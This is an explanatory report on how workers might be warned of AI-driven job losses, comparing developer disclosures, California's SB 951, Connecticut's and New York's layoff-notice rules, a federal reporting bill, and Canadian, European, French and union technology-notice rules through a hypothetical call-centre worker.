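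A labour ministry could do more with the same data. In American payroll records, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where Claude automated more of the work. If a ministry saw automated use rising in an occupation, it could check whether hiring there had started to fall and, if so, warn colleges and job centres. But a rise in Claude's use may only mean that customers switched from another developer. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that one company's data can't give the whole picture.

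OpenAI's economists have studied how people use ChatGPT, and the company has reported that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. If each of the insurer's 200 representatives saved that much, they would free 8 to 13 percent of an eight-hour day, the equivalent of 17 to 25 jobs. The insurer might use the time to answer calls faster, or it might let 20 people go. A ministry couldn't tell from the time saved which would happen, so it would need to ask employers.

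### The dispute over OpenAI's research

Two people left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025, which raised doubts about what the company was willing to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises reporting by *WIRED*. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September. *WIRED*'s sources said his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". People speaking anonymously also said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job displacement and preferred positive findings.

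OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024, and that the team analysed disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he said the company was more than a research institution, because it put AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results.

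Both accounts could be accurate, since a growing team can publish more while leaving out the findings its managers like least. But the accusation rests on a farewell message and anonymous sources, and eWeek doesn't identify a specific result that OpenAI held back. Settling the matter would require a list of the studies the team had started, with the outcome of each. Cunningham now works on measuring AI's capabilities, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

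The dispute is a reason for a ministry to ask for data rather than conclusions. If OpenAI released the same usage figures every quarter, its managers would have less freedom to choose which ones people saw.

### What developers could disclose

Proposals for developers to disclose more came before Amodei's warning. In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several developers, published its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*. It asked developers to commit publicly to identifying, disclosing and reducing the risk of severe harm to the labour market, and to assess how their systems would affect jobs. An assessment of a customer-service agent would have been more useful to Dana than a national unemployment forecast, but the guidelines were voluntary, so developers could choose not to produce one.

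In June 2026 Anthropic went further and supported requiring AI companies, including itself, and other firms to report how they deploy AI and how this affects workers. Its framework would also create a small government unit to track AI in the economy and flag early signs of trouble. In an essay that month, Amodei also asked for better data on displacement. Fortune (2026) quotes him as wanting to give policymakers and businesses "the best chance to adapt and respond".

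Such reports would mostly describe what had already happened. The framework's larger responses begin when unemployment reaches about 10 percent, which would be too late to warn millions of people. It does not commit Anthropic to announcing which occupations its next model is likely to affect.

A developer could make that kind of announcement without predicting layoffs. Before releasing each new model, it could publish how well the model does on common work tasks. It could also publish how fast automated use is growing in each industry. A statistical agency could combine the usage figures from several developers, which would protect their customers' secrets and cover more of the market. Developers might object that publishing test results early would help competitors. Good test results can also overstate how well a model does with real customers.

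Even so, an employer could use the results directly in its planning. If the developer announced that its next model resolved 60 percent of insurance calls in tests, up from 32 percent, the insurer would expect to need 100 representatives instead of 170. Dana's union could ask the insurer that week whether it planned to upgrade.

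## What must American employers disclose about AI and job cuts?

California, Connecticut and New York require some employers to disclose AI's part in a mass layoff, but only when the layoff is already large enough to require notice. These rules don't give workers earlier warning, and they don't cover jobs that disappear because an employer stops hiring. A bill in Congress would cover those jobs too, but employers would report them only after the jobs were gone.

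New York has asked about AI on its layoff form since 2025. The table compares the two newer state laws with the federal bill.

| | California's SB 951 | Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Federal bill S.3108 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force since October 1, 2026 | Not passed |
| Who must disclose | Employers with 75 or more workers at a site | Employers that owe notice under the federal WARN Act | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies, and other companies chosen by regulation |
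| Trigger | A closure, a long-distance move or 50 layoffs within 30 days, with automation as a substantial cause | A closing or layoff large enough for the federal act | The end of each quarter |
| Content | The jobs, the tasks and the type of technology | Whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI |
| Recipient | Workers, the state and local officials | The state's labour department | The Bureau of Labor Statistics |
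| Timing | 60 days before the job loss | 60 days before the job loss | Within 30 days after the quarter |
| Penalty | Back pay and up to $500 a day for a missing notice | The federal act's penalties for a missing notice | None in the text |

### What California adds to a layoff notice

SB 951 amends Cal/WARN, California's own WARN law. According to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), an employer with 75 or more full-time and part-time workers at a site must already give 60 days' notice before closing or relocating the site, or laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. The notice goes to the workers, EDD, the local workforce board and local elected officials.

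Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the notice must contain more when AI or other automated technology causes the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions. The employer has to put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top and then state:

- how many of the layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which locations
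- which of the workers' job functions the technology will take over
- what type of AI system or other technology it is

If the insurer were in California, Dana would learn from her notice that an AI agent was taking over routine calls. If she had assumed that the insurer was just losing customers, this might persuade her to look for work outside call centres. But she would still get the notice on the same day, and notice seems to help people mainly by giving them more time to search.

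The information may be more useful to other people. EDD must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter. A union at another insurer could see that call-centre jobs were going, and a college could reconsider a course.

California employers already had to give notice of mass layoffs, whatever the cause, before SB 951. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties unchanged. News reports can overstate the change. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), for example, describes the law as requiring written notice to workers when AI is responsible for mass layoffs.

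Those penalties apply mostly to employers that give no notice. As under the federal act, such an employer owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, and may owe a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. For the insurer's 60 representatives, two months' pay would total nearly $400,000, and the civil penalty would be at most $30,000.

SB 951 has no separate penalty for an employer that gives notice on time but leaves AI out of it. The civil penalty is for failing to notify state and local officials, and a court might have to decide whether an incomplete notice counts as a failure. The state's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's records and enforce the notice rules, whereas no agency enforces the federal act.

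### How the bill got smaller

The bill California's legislature considered in spring 2026 would have done much more. The law firm Ogletree Deakins described its main terms, and the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) analysed the April 22 version.

| | Bill in spring 2026 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 employees within 30 days |
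| AI's part in the layoff | The whole or primary cause | The whole cause or a substantial one |
| Other jobs with the same employer | Right of first bid, if the employer has more than 100 workers | No such right |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for good cause | No special rule |
| End of hiring for a position | Notice to EDD and the local workforce board | No notice, but a report by EDD |

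Legislators made these changes in stages. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) covers the June 10 hearing. By then, legislators had cut the notice period to 60 days, but a layoff of 25 people within 30 days still required notice. Amendments on June 22 raised that threshold to 50 people.

The bill would also have covered independent contractors and public employers, in an act separate from Cal/WARN. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, warned that two overlapping sets of rules would cause confusion. A community college district replacing staff with AI would have had to give its contractors one kind of notice and its employees another. The bill's author agreed to move the layoff provisions into Cal/WARN, which removed the conflict but left the contractors out.

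The right of first bid might have been the most valuable part for Dana. It would have given her first claim on other positions at the insurer, and moving straight into another job is the benefit of notice best supported by research. Business groups objected that employers would have to rank workers inconsistently when one reorganisation involved both AI and ordinary layoffs. This objection was reasonable, because a representative who lost her job in a recession would need another one just as badly. Public employers said the right would conflict with civil-service rules that require them to fill vacancies by examination and seniority.

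The July draft also required employers to name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI system. The enacted law requires them to give only the system's type, so the state won't be able to add up the job cuts that employers attribute to a particular developer's products.

The hiring notice stayed in the bill longest. Under the July draft, an employer that permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI had to tell EDD which jobs it would no longer fill, how many people had held them in the previous quarter, and whether it had created other jobs in their place. Employers that didn't comply faced a penalty of up to $500 a day. The enacted law instead requires EDD to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

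That report may advise on whether to require such a notice after all, when employers should give it and what it should contain. But it needs to cover only "one or more" of four subjects, and one of the others is a summary of existing research, so EDD could meet the requirement without recommending anything.

The dispute over the bill was partly about timing. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored it, argued that the state needed reliable local data before it could respond to AI. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered a review of Cal/WARN on May 21 and that legislators should wait for it. His executive order also required EDD to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment within 90 days, using unemployment insurance records. The Assembly passed the final version of the bill by 56 votes to 15. On hiring, the Chamber got roughly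 what it wanted, because the state will study the subject before deciding whether employers must disclose anything. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) nevertheless celebrated the bill as part of a package of the country's strongest AI protections.

### When is AI a "substantial" cause?

The June version of the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or other automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that nobody could establish that AI was the whole cause, because budgets, market conditions and reorganisations also influence a layoff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that a layoff due solely to AI was unlikely ever to occur. An employer could have avoided the requirement by pointing to any other reason. Partly in response to the association's objection, the bill's author agreed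 to widen the requirement by adding "or in substantial part".

The law has no definition of "substantial" and no percentage. Three versions of a 60-person layoff at the insurer show how much this leaves open:

- The AI agent takes over the calls that all 60 representatives used to answer. AI is clearly a substantial cause.
- The insurer loses a large client and no longer needs 45 representatives, and the AI agent replaces the other 15. Managers could argue that a quarter of the layoff isn't a substantial part and leave AI out, or they could treat the 15 jobs separately and report them.
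- The insurer lays off 60 people to pay for computing equipment, and nobody automates their work. The law doesn't apply, because AI hasn't replaced or automated their positions.

Some of the largest cuts that people associate with AI resemble the last version. According to the committee's analysis, the software company Oracle laid off 30,000 people worldwide in March 2026 to fund its spending on AI infrastructure. If that was the whole reason, its layoffs in California would not have counted as technology displacement. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, attributed a 40 percent job cut there to AI tools that let smaller teams do the work. That explanation comes much closer to meeting the law's test, though a preference for smaller teams is also a management decision.

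The employer must list functions that the technology "will" automate, so a company that lays people off a few months before its AI agent is ready would probably still have to disclose the agent.

### When California's law takes effect

SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Giella reported July 2027, but the enacted text sets no starting date, so California's general rule applies. Under that rule, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period from its enactment. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, so the 90 days end on December 29. The California State Senate's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) also lists January 1, 2027 as the date new statutes take effect.

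An employer that relied on the later date could leave AI out of six months of notices. A notice sent in December 2026 for a layoff in February probably doesn't need the new information, because the requirement covers what employers put in the notice and would not yet be in force when the notice was sent.

The state may not be fully ready to implement SB 951. In late November 2026, EDD's instructions to employers still didn't mention the law. In the spring, the department had told legislators that the computer changes for the earlier, larger bill could make a January start infeasible. It estimated the cost at $1.8 million, plus at least $400,000 a year. The department will have fewer notices to process under the enacted law, but its first quarterly summaries could still be late.

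### Connecticut's broader question

Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Most of the act concerns matters other than layoffs, such as online safety and automated hiring decisions. Its layoff provision applies to employers that send the state a notice under the federal WARN Act.

Since October 1, 2026, the employer has had to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to" its use of AI or another change in technology, according to the provision quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings. The National Law Review explains that this disclosure goes to the Connecticut Department of Labor. It therefore warns the state before the layoff, but Dana might never see it.

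Connecticut's "related to" covers more than California's "substantial part". It could include the 45 and 15 split at the insurer, and arguably a layoff that pays for AI equipment. It might also cover a layoff in which managers used AI only to choose whom to dismiss. An employer would find it harder to justify answering "no" in Connecticut than in California.

A "yes" from a Connecticut employer could refer to an AI agent that replaced 60 people or to a new telephone system that played a small part in the decision. In California the employer has to give the number of jobs and describe the tasks, which would be far more useful for measuring displacement.

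### Reporting after jobs have gone

The federal bill would produce statistics rather than warnings. S.3108, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), is the bill that Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics how many people in the United States it had:

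- laid off, substantially because AI replaced or automated their work
- hired, substantially because it had adopted AI
- started or helped to retrain because of AI

The employer would also report how many recently occupied positions it had decided not to fill because of AI. The Bureau would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter, and twice a year it would estimate the net effect on jobs.

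Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report from the start. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which other companies must report, based on factors such as their workforce and revenue. If Dana's insurer were a mutual company, owned by its policyholders, its duty to report would depend on that decision. The bill has no penalty for failing to report or for reporting the wrong number.

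Employers would also have to classify their figures by industry, but not by occupation unless the Bureau asked for more. The public could learn that insurers had cut 5,000 jobs because of AI without learning whether the workers were call-centre staff or accountants. California's notices will include the occupation.

A report on past events can still warn people about future ones. The insurer stops filling vacancies in spring 2027, more than a year before it lays anyone off. If it is publicly traded and the bill is law by then, it would have to include those unfilled jobs in its quarterly reports. The bill requires the Bureau to publish the data behind its totals, and the bill's confidentiality rules mention only companies that aren't publicly traded. If the published data includes figures for individual companies, Dana could learn by the end of November 2027, about ten months before her layoff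 notice, that her employer was replacing departing staff with AI.

The bill would miss jobs that a company never creates. If a growing insurer buys an AI agent instead of hiring 50 more representatives, it has no unfilled positions to report because nobody has left a job.

Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026, according to Giella. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. New York legislators have proposed annual reporting in a state bill, the AI Labor Information Act (S.8706/A.9581).

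### Forty layoffs and a hiring freeze

The table shows what an insurer with 200 representatives at one site would have to disclose in California from January 2027, and in Connecticut today, if it replaced some of their work with an AI agent.

| What the insurer does | California | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lays off 80 people at once | Notice with details of the AI's role | AI disclosure to the state |
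| Lays off 40 people at once | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lays off 40 people in January and 40 in March | Nothing under state law | Probably an AI disclosure to the state |
| Leaves 40 posts empty as people quit or retire | Nothing | Nothing |

The single cut of 40 is ten people too small for California's law, though the spring version of SB 951 would have covered it and given the workers 90 days' notice. The cut falls further short in Connecticut, where the federal act's one-third rule requires a layoff of about 66 people at a site of 200. New York asks about AI only when an employer already owes the state a notice, so its question doesn't cover small cuts either.

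Splitting a layoff matters more in California because the state counts only people laid off within 30 days, while the federal act generally counts layoffs over 90 days together. Under the federal act, the January and March layoffs total 80 people, or 40 percent of the site, which is enough to require a federal notice. The Californian insurer would have to give that notice too, but SB 951's extra contents apply only to notices under state law.

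Spreading cuts across sites has a similar effect. A company that lays off ten people at each of 20 offices eliminates 200 jobs without reaching California's threshold at any of them. California also counts only employees who have worked for at least six of the previous 12 months. If the insurer lays off 55 people and ten of them started last month, only 45 count, which is too few to require notice.

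California is stricter about moving call-centre work abroad. According to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), an employer that relocates a call centre to another country must give notice whatever share of its workforce is affected. If it doesn't, it can't receive new state grants or state-guaranteed loans for five years, or claim a tax credit for five tax years. Neither penalty applies to an employer that uses an AI agent to take the calls instead.

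Neither state law covers the hiring freeze, and the dropped California notice requirement might not have covered it either. That requirement applied when an employer permanently stopped hiring for a position. An insurer that is shrinking from 200 representatives to 100 expects to hire again once it reaches 100, so it could truthfully call the freeze temporary. S.3108 would count the 40 unfilled positions whether or not the freeze was permanent.

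## Where must employers give notice of new technology itself?

Canada's federal labour law, the laws of European Union countries and some American union contracts require employers to announce or discuss new technology before they introduce it. The employer may not yet have decided on any layoffs, so this notice can come more than a year before a layoff notice. It goes to a union or a works council (an elected body that represents a company's staff), and workers who have neither usually get no notice. Researchers have hardly studied whether this notice improves workers' chances of finding another job.

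### Canada's 120-day rule

The *Canada Labour Code* (1985) requires an employer with a collective agreement to give the union 120 days' written notice of a "technological change" likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of the employees under the agreement. A change counts only if the employer brings in a different kind of equipment or material than it used before and changes how it works as a direct result.

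The notice must state what the change is, when it will happen, roughly how many employees it is likely to affect, what kind of work they do and what it will probably mean for them. If the union asks, the employer must also explain its reasons and name the people likely to be affected first.

The union then has 30 days to ask a tribunal, the Canada Industrial Relations Board, for permission to reopen the collective agreement. The employer can't introduce the technology while the board is deciding. If the board gives permission, the employer must wait until the two sides reach an agreement or meet the legal conditions for a strike or lockout. A union could therefore negotiate retraining and severance before the employer starts using an AI agent to answer calls.

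Industrial relations cases at the Canada Industrial Relations Board took an average of 296 days, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24*. An employer facing a delay that long would have a strong reason to settle with the union, although the average covers every kind of dispute and the board may decide urgent ones faster.

If an employer gives no notice, the board can halt the change for up to 120 days, reinstate workers who lost their jobs and order the employer to repay their lost wages. These remedies are stronger than those of the WARN Act, under which a court can't stop a layoff.

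Employers can avoid the rule by giving notice of the change before they negotiate the collective agreement, or by agreeing with the union on another procedure for settling such matters. They can also avoid it if the agreement promises help for affected workers and states that the notice rules don't apply.

The Code covers only industries that the federal government regulates, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications. These industries had about 1,060,000 private-sector employees in late 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Building Canada Strong for All* (2026). If Dana answered calls for a unionised Canadian bank, the rule would protect her. Insurers are not on the government's list of federally regulated industries, so at a Canadian insurer she would depend on provincial law.

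### Why unions rarely won

The most detailed evaluation, Peirce's *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada*, dates back to 1987. It found that the federal board had approved only one of about 25 applications since 1973. Saskatchewan's board had approved none of its 17, and Manitoba's had never received an application. British Columbia, which had a broader law, sided with unions in four of nine cases.

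Many applications failed because the change did not affect a "significant number" of employees. When Manitoba Pool Elevators computerised its record-keeping, it laid off more than half of the clerical staff in the affected group. The federal board accepted that this was a technological change, but considered the layoffs too few because they amounted to only about 4 percent of everyone under the collective agreement. By that reasoning, an employer with 2,000 people under one agreement could lay off 60 call-centre workers, or 3 percent, without giving notice.

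Another difficulty is whether new software counts as a technological change. In 1983 an arbitrator decided that new software at the University of Toronto's library did not, although six layoffs followed. Two years later, another arbitrator decided much the same when Canada Post reprogrammed its sorting machines without replacing them. Both were interpreting union contracts rather than the Code, and a third arbitrator took a broader view in a similar Canada Post case. But the Code still refers to "equipment or material", so an employer whose AI agent runs on its existing computers could argue that it owes no notice. The union would have a good reply, because the board had accepted computerised record-keeping as a technological change.

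The one successful federal application concerned a grain terminal in Prince Rupert that replaced blackboards with computers and reduced the number of workers it needed by almost three-quarters. Even in that case, the board did not make the employer give further notice, and Peirce found that the union gained nothing tangible.

A survey of about 1,000 Canadian workplaces gives some reason to doubt that a low number of applications meant employers were giving notice and settling with their unions. Technology had changed in 80 percent of the unionised workplaces over five years, but only 46 percent had negotiated over it. Unions that asked for a notice clause got one in 19 of 31 cases.

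More recent research describes contracts rather than their effects. Stanford (2023) identified 350 technology provisions in a review covering 40 Canadian unions, and Montreuil and Foucher (2023) analysed the wording of such provisions in more than 500 agreements. Neither study shows whether workers covered by the provisions kept their jobs or found new ones sooner. The Canadian studies of layoff notice can't show this either, because they followed people who had already been displaced.

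### Different rules in the provinces

British Columbia's current law could require notice of an AI agent even if software does not count as equipment. According to Mondaq's *To bargain or not to bargain*, an employer must give the union notice of any "measure, policy, practice or change" that affects the working conditions or job security of a significant number of employees under a collective agreement. But the notice period is 60 days, half the federal one. The employer and union must then meet and try in good faith to develop a plan to help the workers adjust.

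The negotiations don't have to produce an agreement. Saskatchewan has a similar duty for technological or organisational change, and MLT Aikins' *Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board* describes a dispute over the closure of a plant in Regina. The employer gave more than 100 days' notice and agreed to negotiate, though it denied that the law applied. The talks produced no plan, and the employer closed the plant 86 days after the union had asked to bargain. In Ontario, the most populous province, the labour relations law has no technological-change provisions, according to Blair's *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0* (2025).

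The federal government consulted on changes to the Code in spring 2026, but its questions about AI concerned training rather than notice. Its topics for a second round in July did not include AI. Unifor's *Employment and Social Development Canada's consultation* (2026), a submission from Canada's largest private-sector union, asked for continuing access to information about automation and for employers to disclose when they extend an AI tool to a new purpose. The second request would matter in a call centre, where an AI agent might start with address changes and move on to insurance claims a year later.

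### What European employers must discuss

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets minimum rules that each member country puts into its own law. Countries can choose to apply them to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers must inform and consult worker representatives about two matters that bear directly on AI:

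- the probable development of employment, especially when jobs are under threat
- decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised

The first comes close to requiring a workforce forecast. If Dana's insurer were in the European Union, its managers would probably have to discuss with the representatives their March 2027 estimate that 200 positions will become 100. The second would cover the AI agent itself if the agent substantially changed the work. The employer must consult on such decisions "with a view to reaching an agreement", but doesn't have to reach one.

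The directive requires that representatives get the information early enough to study it and prepare, but it sets no number of days. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

Dana might still hear nothing, because an employer with a legitimate reason can give representatives information in confidence, and they generally may not pass it on to the staff. The representatives could use a confidential forecast to negotiate severance, but Dana wouldn't have it when deciding whether to take a course. Countries can also let an employer withhold information from the representatives if disclosing it would seriously harm the business.

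A separate directive, 98/59/EC, covers collective redundancies, the European term for large layoffs. An employer considering them must consult worker representatives in good time, and the layoffs generally can't take effect until 30 days after the employer notifies the public authorities. The duty to consult begins later than the duty to discuss new technology, but before the employer has made a final decision.

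### French judges and AI pilots

French law explicitly requires an employer with at least 50 staff to consult its works council, the *comité social et économique*, on the introduction of new technology. The council can call in an expert and give an opinion, which the employer is free to reject. Several companies have been taken to court for starting to use AI before the council had given its opinion.

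In the best-known case, a company wanted to test several AI applications and did not consult its council despite repeated requests. The council went to court in Nanterre, near Paris, and the company then opened a consultation. According to the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the dispute was over whether the employer had to consult before the experiment, or only when it used the results to decide on a permanent system. On February 14, 2025, the court found that the company had already begun deploying the tools during the pilot. The court suspended them until the consultation was over, according to the union CGT Services publics (2025). Mondaq describes the decision as the first by a French court on introducing AI in a company.

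The ruling doesn't settle whether every small test requires consultation. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* suggests the duty to consult may begin only with the first concrete experiments. It warns employers that consultation could delay a project by one month, or two if the council appoints an expert.

Other courts have ruled both ways. In July 2025, a judge in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at Groupe Moniteur and Gisi, two press subsidiaries of Infopro Digital (SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*). The judge found it beyond serious dispute that AI was a new technology whose use in the press could affect working conditions, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. But in February 2026, a Paris court decided that an employer did not have to consult its council about Microsoft's Copilot 365, an assistant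 that helps staff with some of their tasks (CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*). An AI agent that answers customers' calls without a person would be a much bigger change than Copilot.

A lawsuit can delay a project even before a judge rules. According to a judgment of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), CS Group France told its central works council about two new software tools in September 2025. The council asked for a formal consultation the same day and sued in November, and the company suspended the tools while it waited for the ruling. These cases protect the council's right to discuss a project but don't require the employer to keep anyone's job.

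French companies with at least 300 employees must also negotiate with unions, at least once every four years, over how they will manage future jobs and skills. This duty doesn't depend on buying new technology, so the insurer and its unions could discuss call-centre jobs before the insurer had chosen an AI agent. But AI can change a lot in four years, and a company that negotiated in 2024 might not have to negotiate again until 2028, the year of Dana's layoff.

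### Six months' notice in Las Vegas

In the United States, some unions have negotiated notice of new technology. The Culinary Union represents about 60,000 hospitality workers in Las Vegas and Reno. In 2018, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment agreed with the union to give 180 days' warning of new technology, provide training, and try to find other jobs for displaced workers (Culinary Union's *Hotel workers fret over a new rival Alexa at the front desk*).

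The union's 2023 contracts went further. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports that Caesars must give six months' notice before it introduces AI, robotics or other new technology. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* (2023) adds that the union takes part in choosing prototypes and suppliers. Workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year of service and six more months of health and pension benefits. Dana would have ten years' service when she was laid off, so she would receive $20,000, about half a year's pay.

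The contracts' protections also apply if an AI system has no effect on jobs when it is introduced but later improves and eliminates some, according to Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer (Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*). The Nevada Independent reported that the official contract language was not released, so these descriptions come from union officials.

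The union seems to use its rights much more often than Canadian unions used theirs. Three years after the 2023 contracts, Pappageorge said the union had invoked the technology protections "multiple times every month" (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*). His statement doesn't show how many workers kept their jobs as a result.

### How much sooner would Dana hear?

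Suppose the insurer's AI agent starts answering calls on July 1, 2027, and Dana's job ends at the beginning of November 2028. The table shows the deadline each rule would set for giving notice if it applied to her workplace. The French date is based on a two-month consultation.

| Rule | Latest date | Time before Dana's job ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas union contracts | January 1, 2027 | 22 months |
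| Canada Labour Code | March 3, 2027 | 20 months |
| French consultation | Early May 2027 | 18 months |
| British Columbia's law | May 2, 2027 | 18 months |
| WARN Act | Early September 2028 | 2 months |

Most of the extra time comes from the 16 months between the agent's first call and the layoff. If the insurer laid people off on the day the agent started, they would get four months' notice under the Canadian federal rule and 60 days under British Columbia's, the same as under the WARN Act.

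The earlier notice is also less certain, because the insurer can't yet say how many people it will lay off. A union can still use it to negotiate severance that the insurer pays only if layoffs happen. If the agent works poorly and no one is laid off, the agreement costs the insurer very little.

Dana has no such protection unless her call centre has a union with a similar contract. Under American law, employers face questions about AI only once they are planning a mass layoff. Most Canadians in the private sector also lack this protection, since only about one in six had a collective agreement, according to a 2021 report by the Centre for Future Work. In Europe, employees may not be covered if their company is too small to meet the directive's thresholds.

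Nobody has to tell would-be applicants about a hiring freeze either, though a union or works council might learn of it when the employer introduces the AI agent.

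## Would companies tell the truth about AI and layoffs?

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to investors and to omit it from reports to the state, and hardly anyone checks either account. In the first year that New York asked employers filing layoff notices whether technology had contributed, none of the 162 that filed said it had. Yet companies across the United States attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

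A wrong explanation can mislead workers as well as statisticians. If the insurer blames AI for a layoff caused by the loss of a client, Dana may give up on call-centre work that other employers still need. If it blames "economic conditions" for a layoff caused by its AI agent, she may spend months applying for jobs that are about to disappear too.

### How the two records are collected

Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The question covers any kind of automation, not just AI. Employers answer by ticking a box and then naming the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that the notice covers layoffs of at least 25 full-time employees if they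 make up at least a third of a site's workforce, and layoffs of at least 250 regardless of their share.

By early 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none named AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The newest published count is still zero, but it may add little new information. National Law Review's figure in May was again "more than 160" companies. Giella repeated the zero in December, but that count covered "the year since New York made the change", which ended in March. An employer could have ticked the box since then without being counted in any of these reports.

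Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles its national count of job cuts from sources such as public statements and government filings, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The firm records the reason the employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these stated reasons are not an independent measure of what caused each cut.

Challenger also counts planned cuts, some of which are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so Challenger probably counted the whole plan at once. A company with a similar plan in New York would file notices only 90 days before each large layoff, and none for jobs it removed through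 attrition.

A few big announcements make up much of the AI total. Companies attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, according to CME Group (2026), and 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The November figure was more than 16 times October's. May and November together account for 42 percent of the year's total so far.

### Why did no employer in New York name AI?

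One possibility is that AI caused very few of the layoffs. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Oxford Economics in which AI accounted for 4.5 percent of the job cuts that American employers announced in the first 11 months of 2025. The same share of the 28,300 workers in New York would be about 1,300.

Whether zero is surprising depends on how many employers would have laid off those 1,300 workers. If one employer in 20 had laid people off because of AI, the chance that none of 162 employers had would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.95^162). If one in 100 had, the chance would be about 20 percent. Rarity could therefore explain the result only if a few companies made nearly all the AI cuts.

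The form may also have confused employers. They gave reasons such as economic circumstances, a lost contract or a relocation, all of which can be true even when AI contributed to the layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York never amended its WARN statute to include the question, and National Law Review suggests that employers may therefore not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether a partial cause is enough. Gutstein and Uddin, however, call the box mandatory.

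At least a few cautious employers should have ticked the box unnecessarily, if only out of confusion. None did, which suggests that employers saw a risk in ticking it and none in leaving it blank. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned of this reluctance two months before the question appeared. A ticked box gives journalists and unions an official document linking the employer to AI job losses, and the employer gets nothing in return.

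Some of the employers that left the box blank had talked about AI elsewhere. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices without selecting technology, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Goldman's leaders had told staff in an October 2025 memo, quoted by Fortune (2025), that the bank's efficiency goals needed to reflect the gains that would come from AI. The memo doesn't show that the bank's notices were false, because it was about future savings, and a company can expect AI to shrink its workforce while laying people off this year for another reason. Amazon's chief executive, for instance, blamed Amazon's first round of cuts on the company's culture.

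Challenger's own figures suggest that companies used to avoid the word "AI" in public too. In the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 cuts to technology but only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some AI cuts were hidden under "technological update". Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) put the AI total for the full year at 54,836. AI did not improve enough in those months to explain the whole increase. A few very large layoffs explain part of it, but companies had probably also become more willing to name AI.

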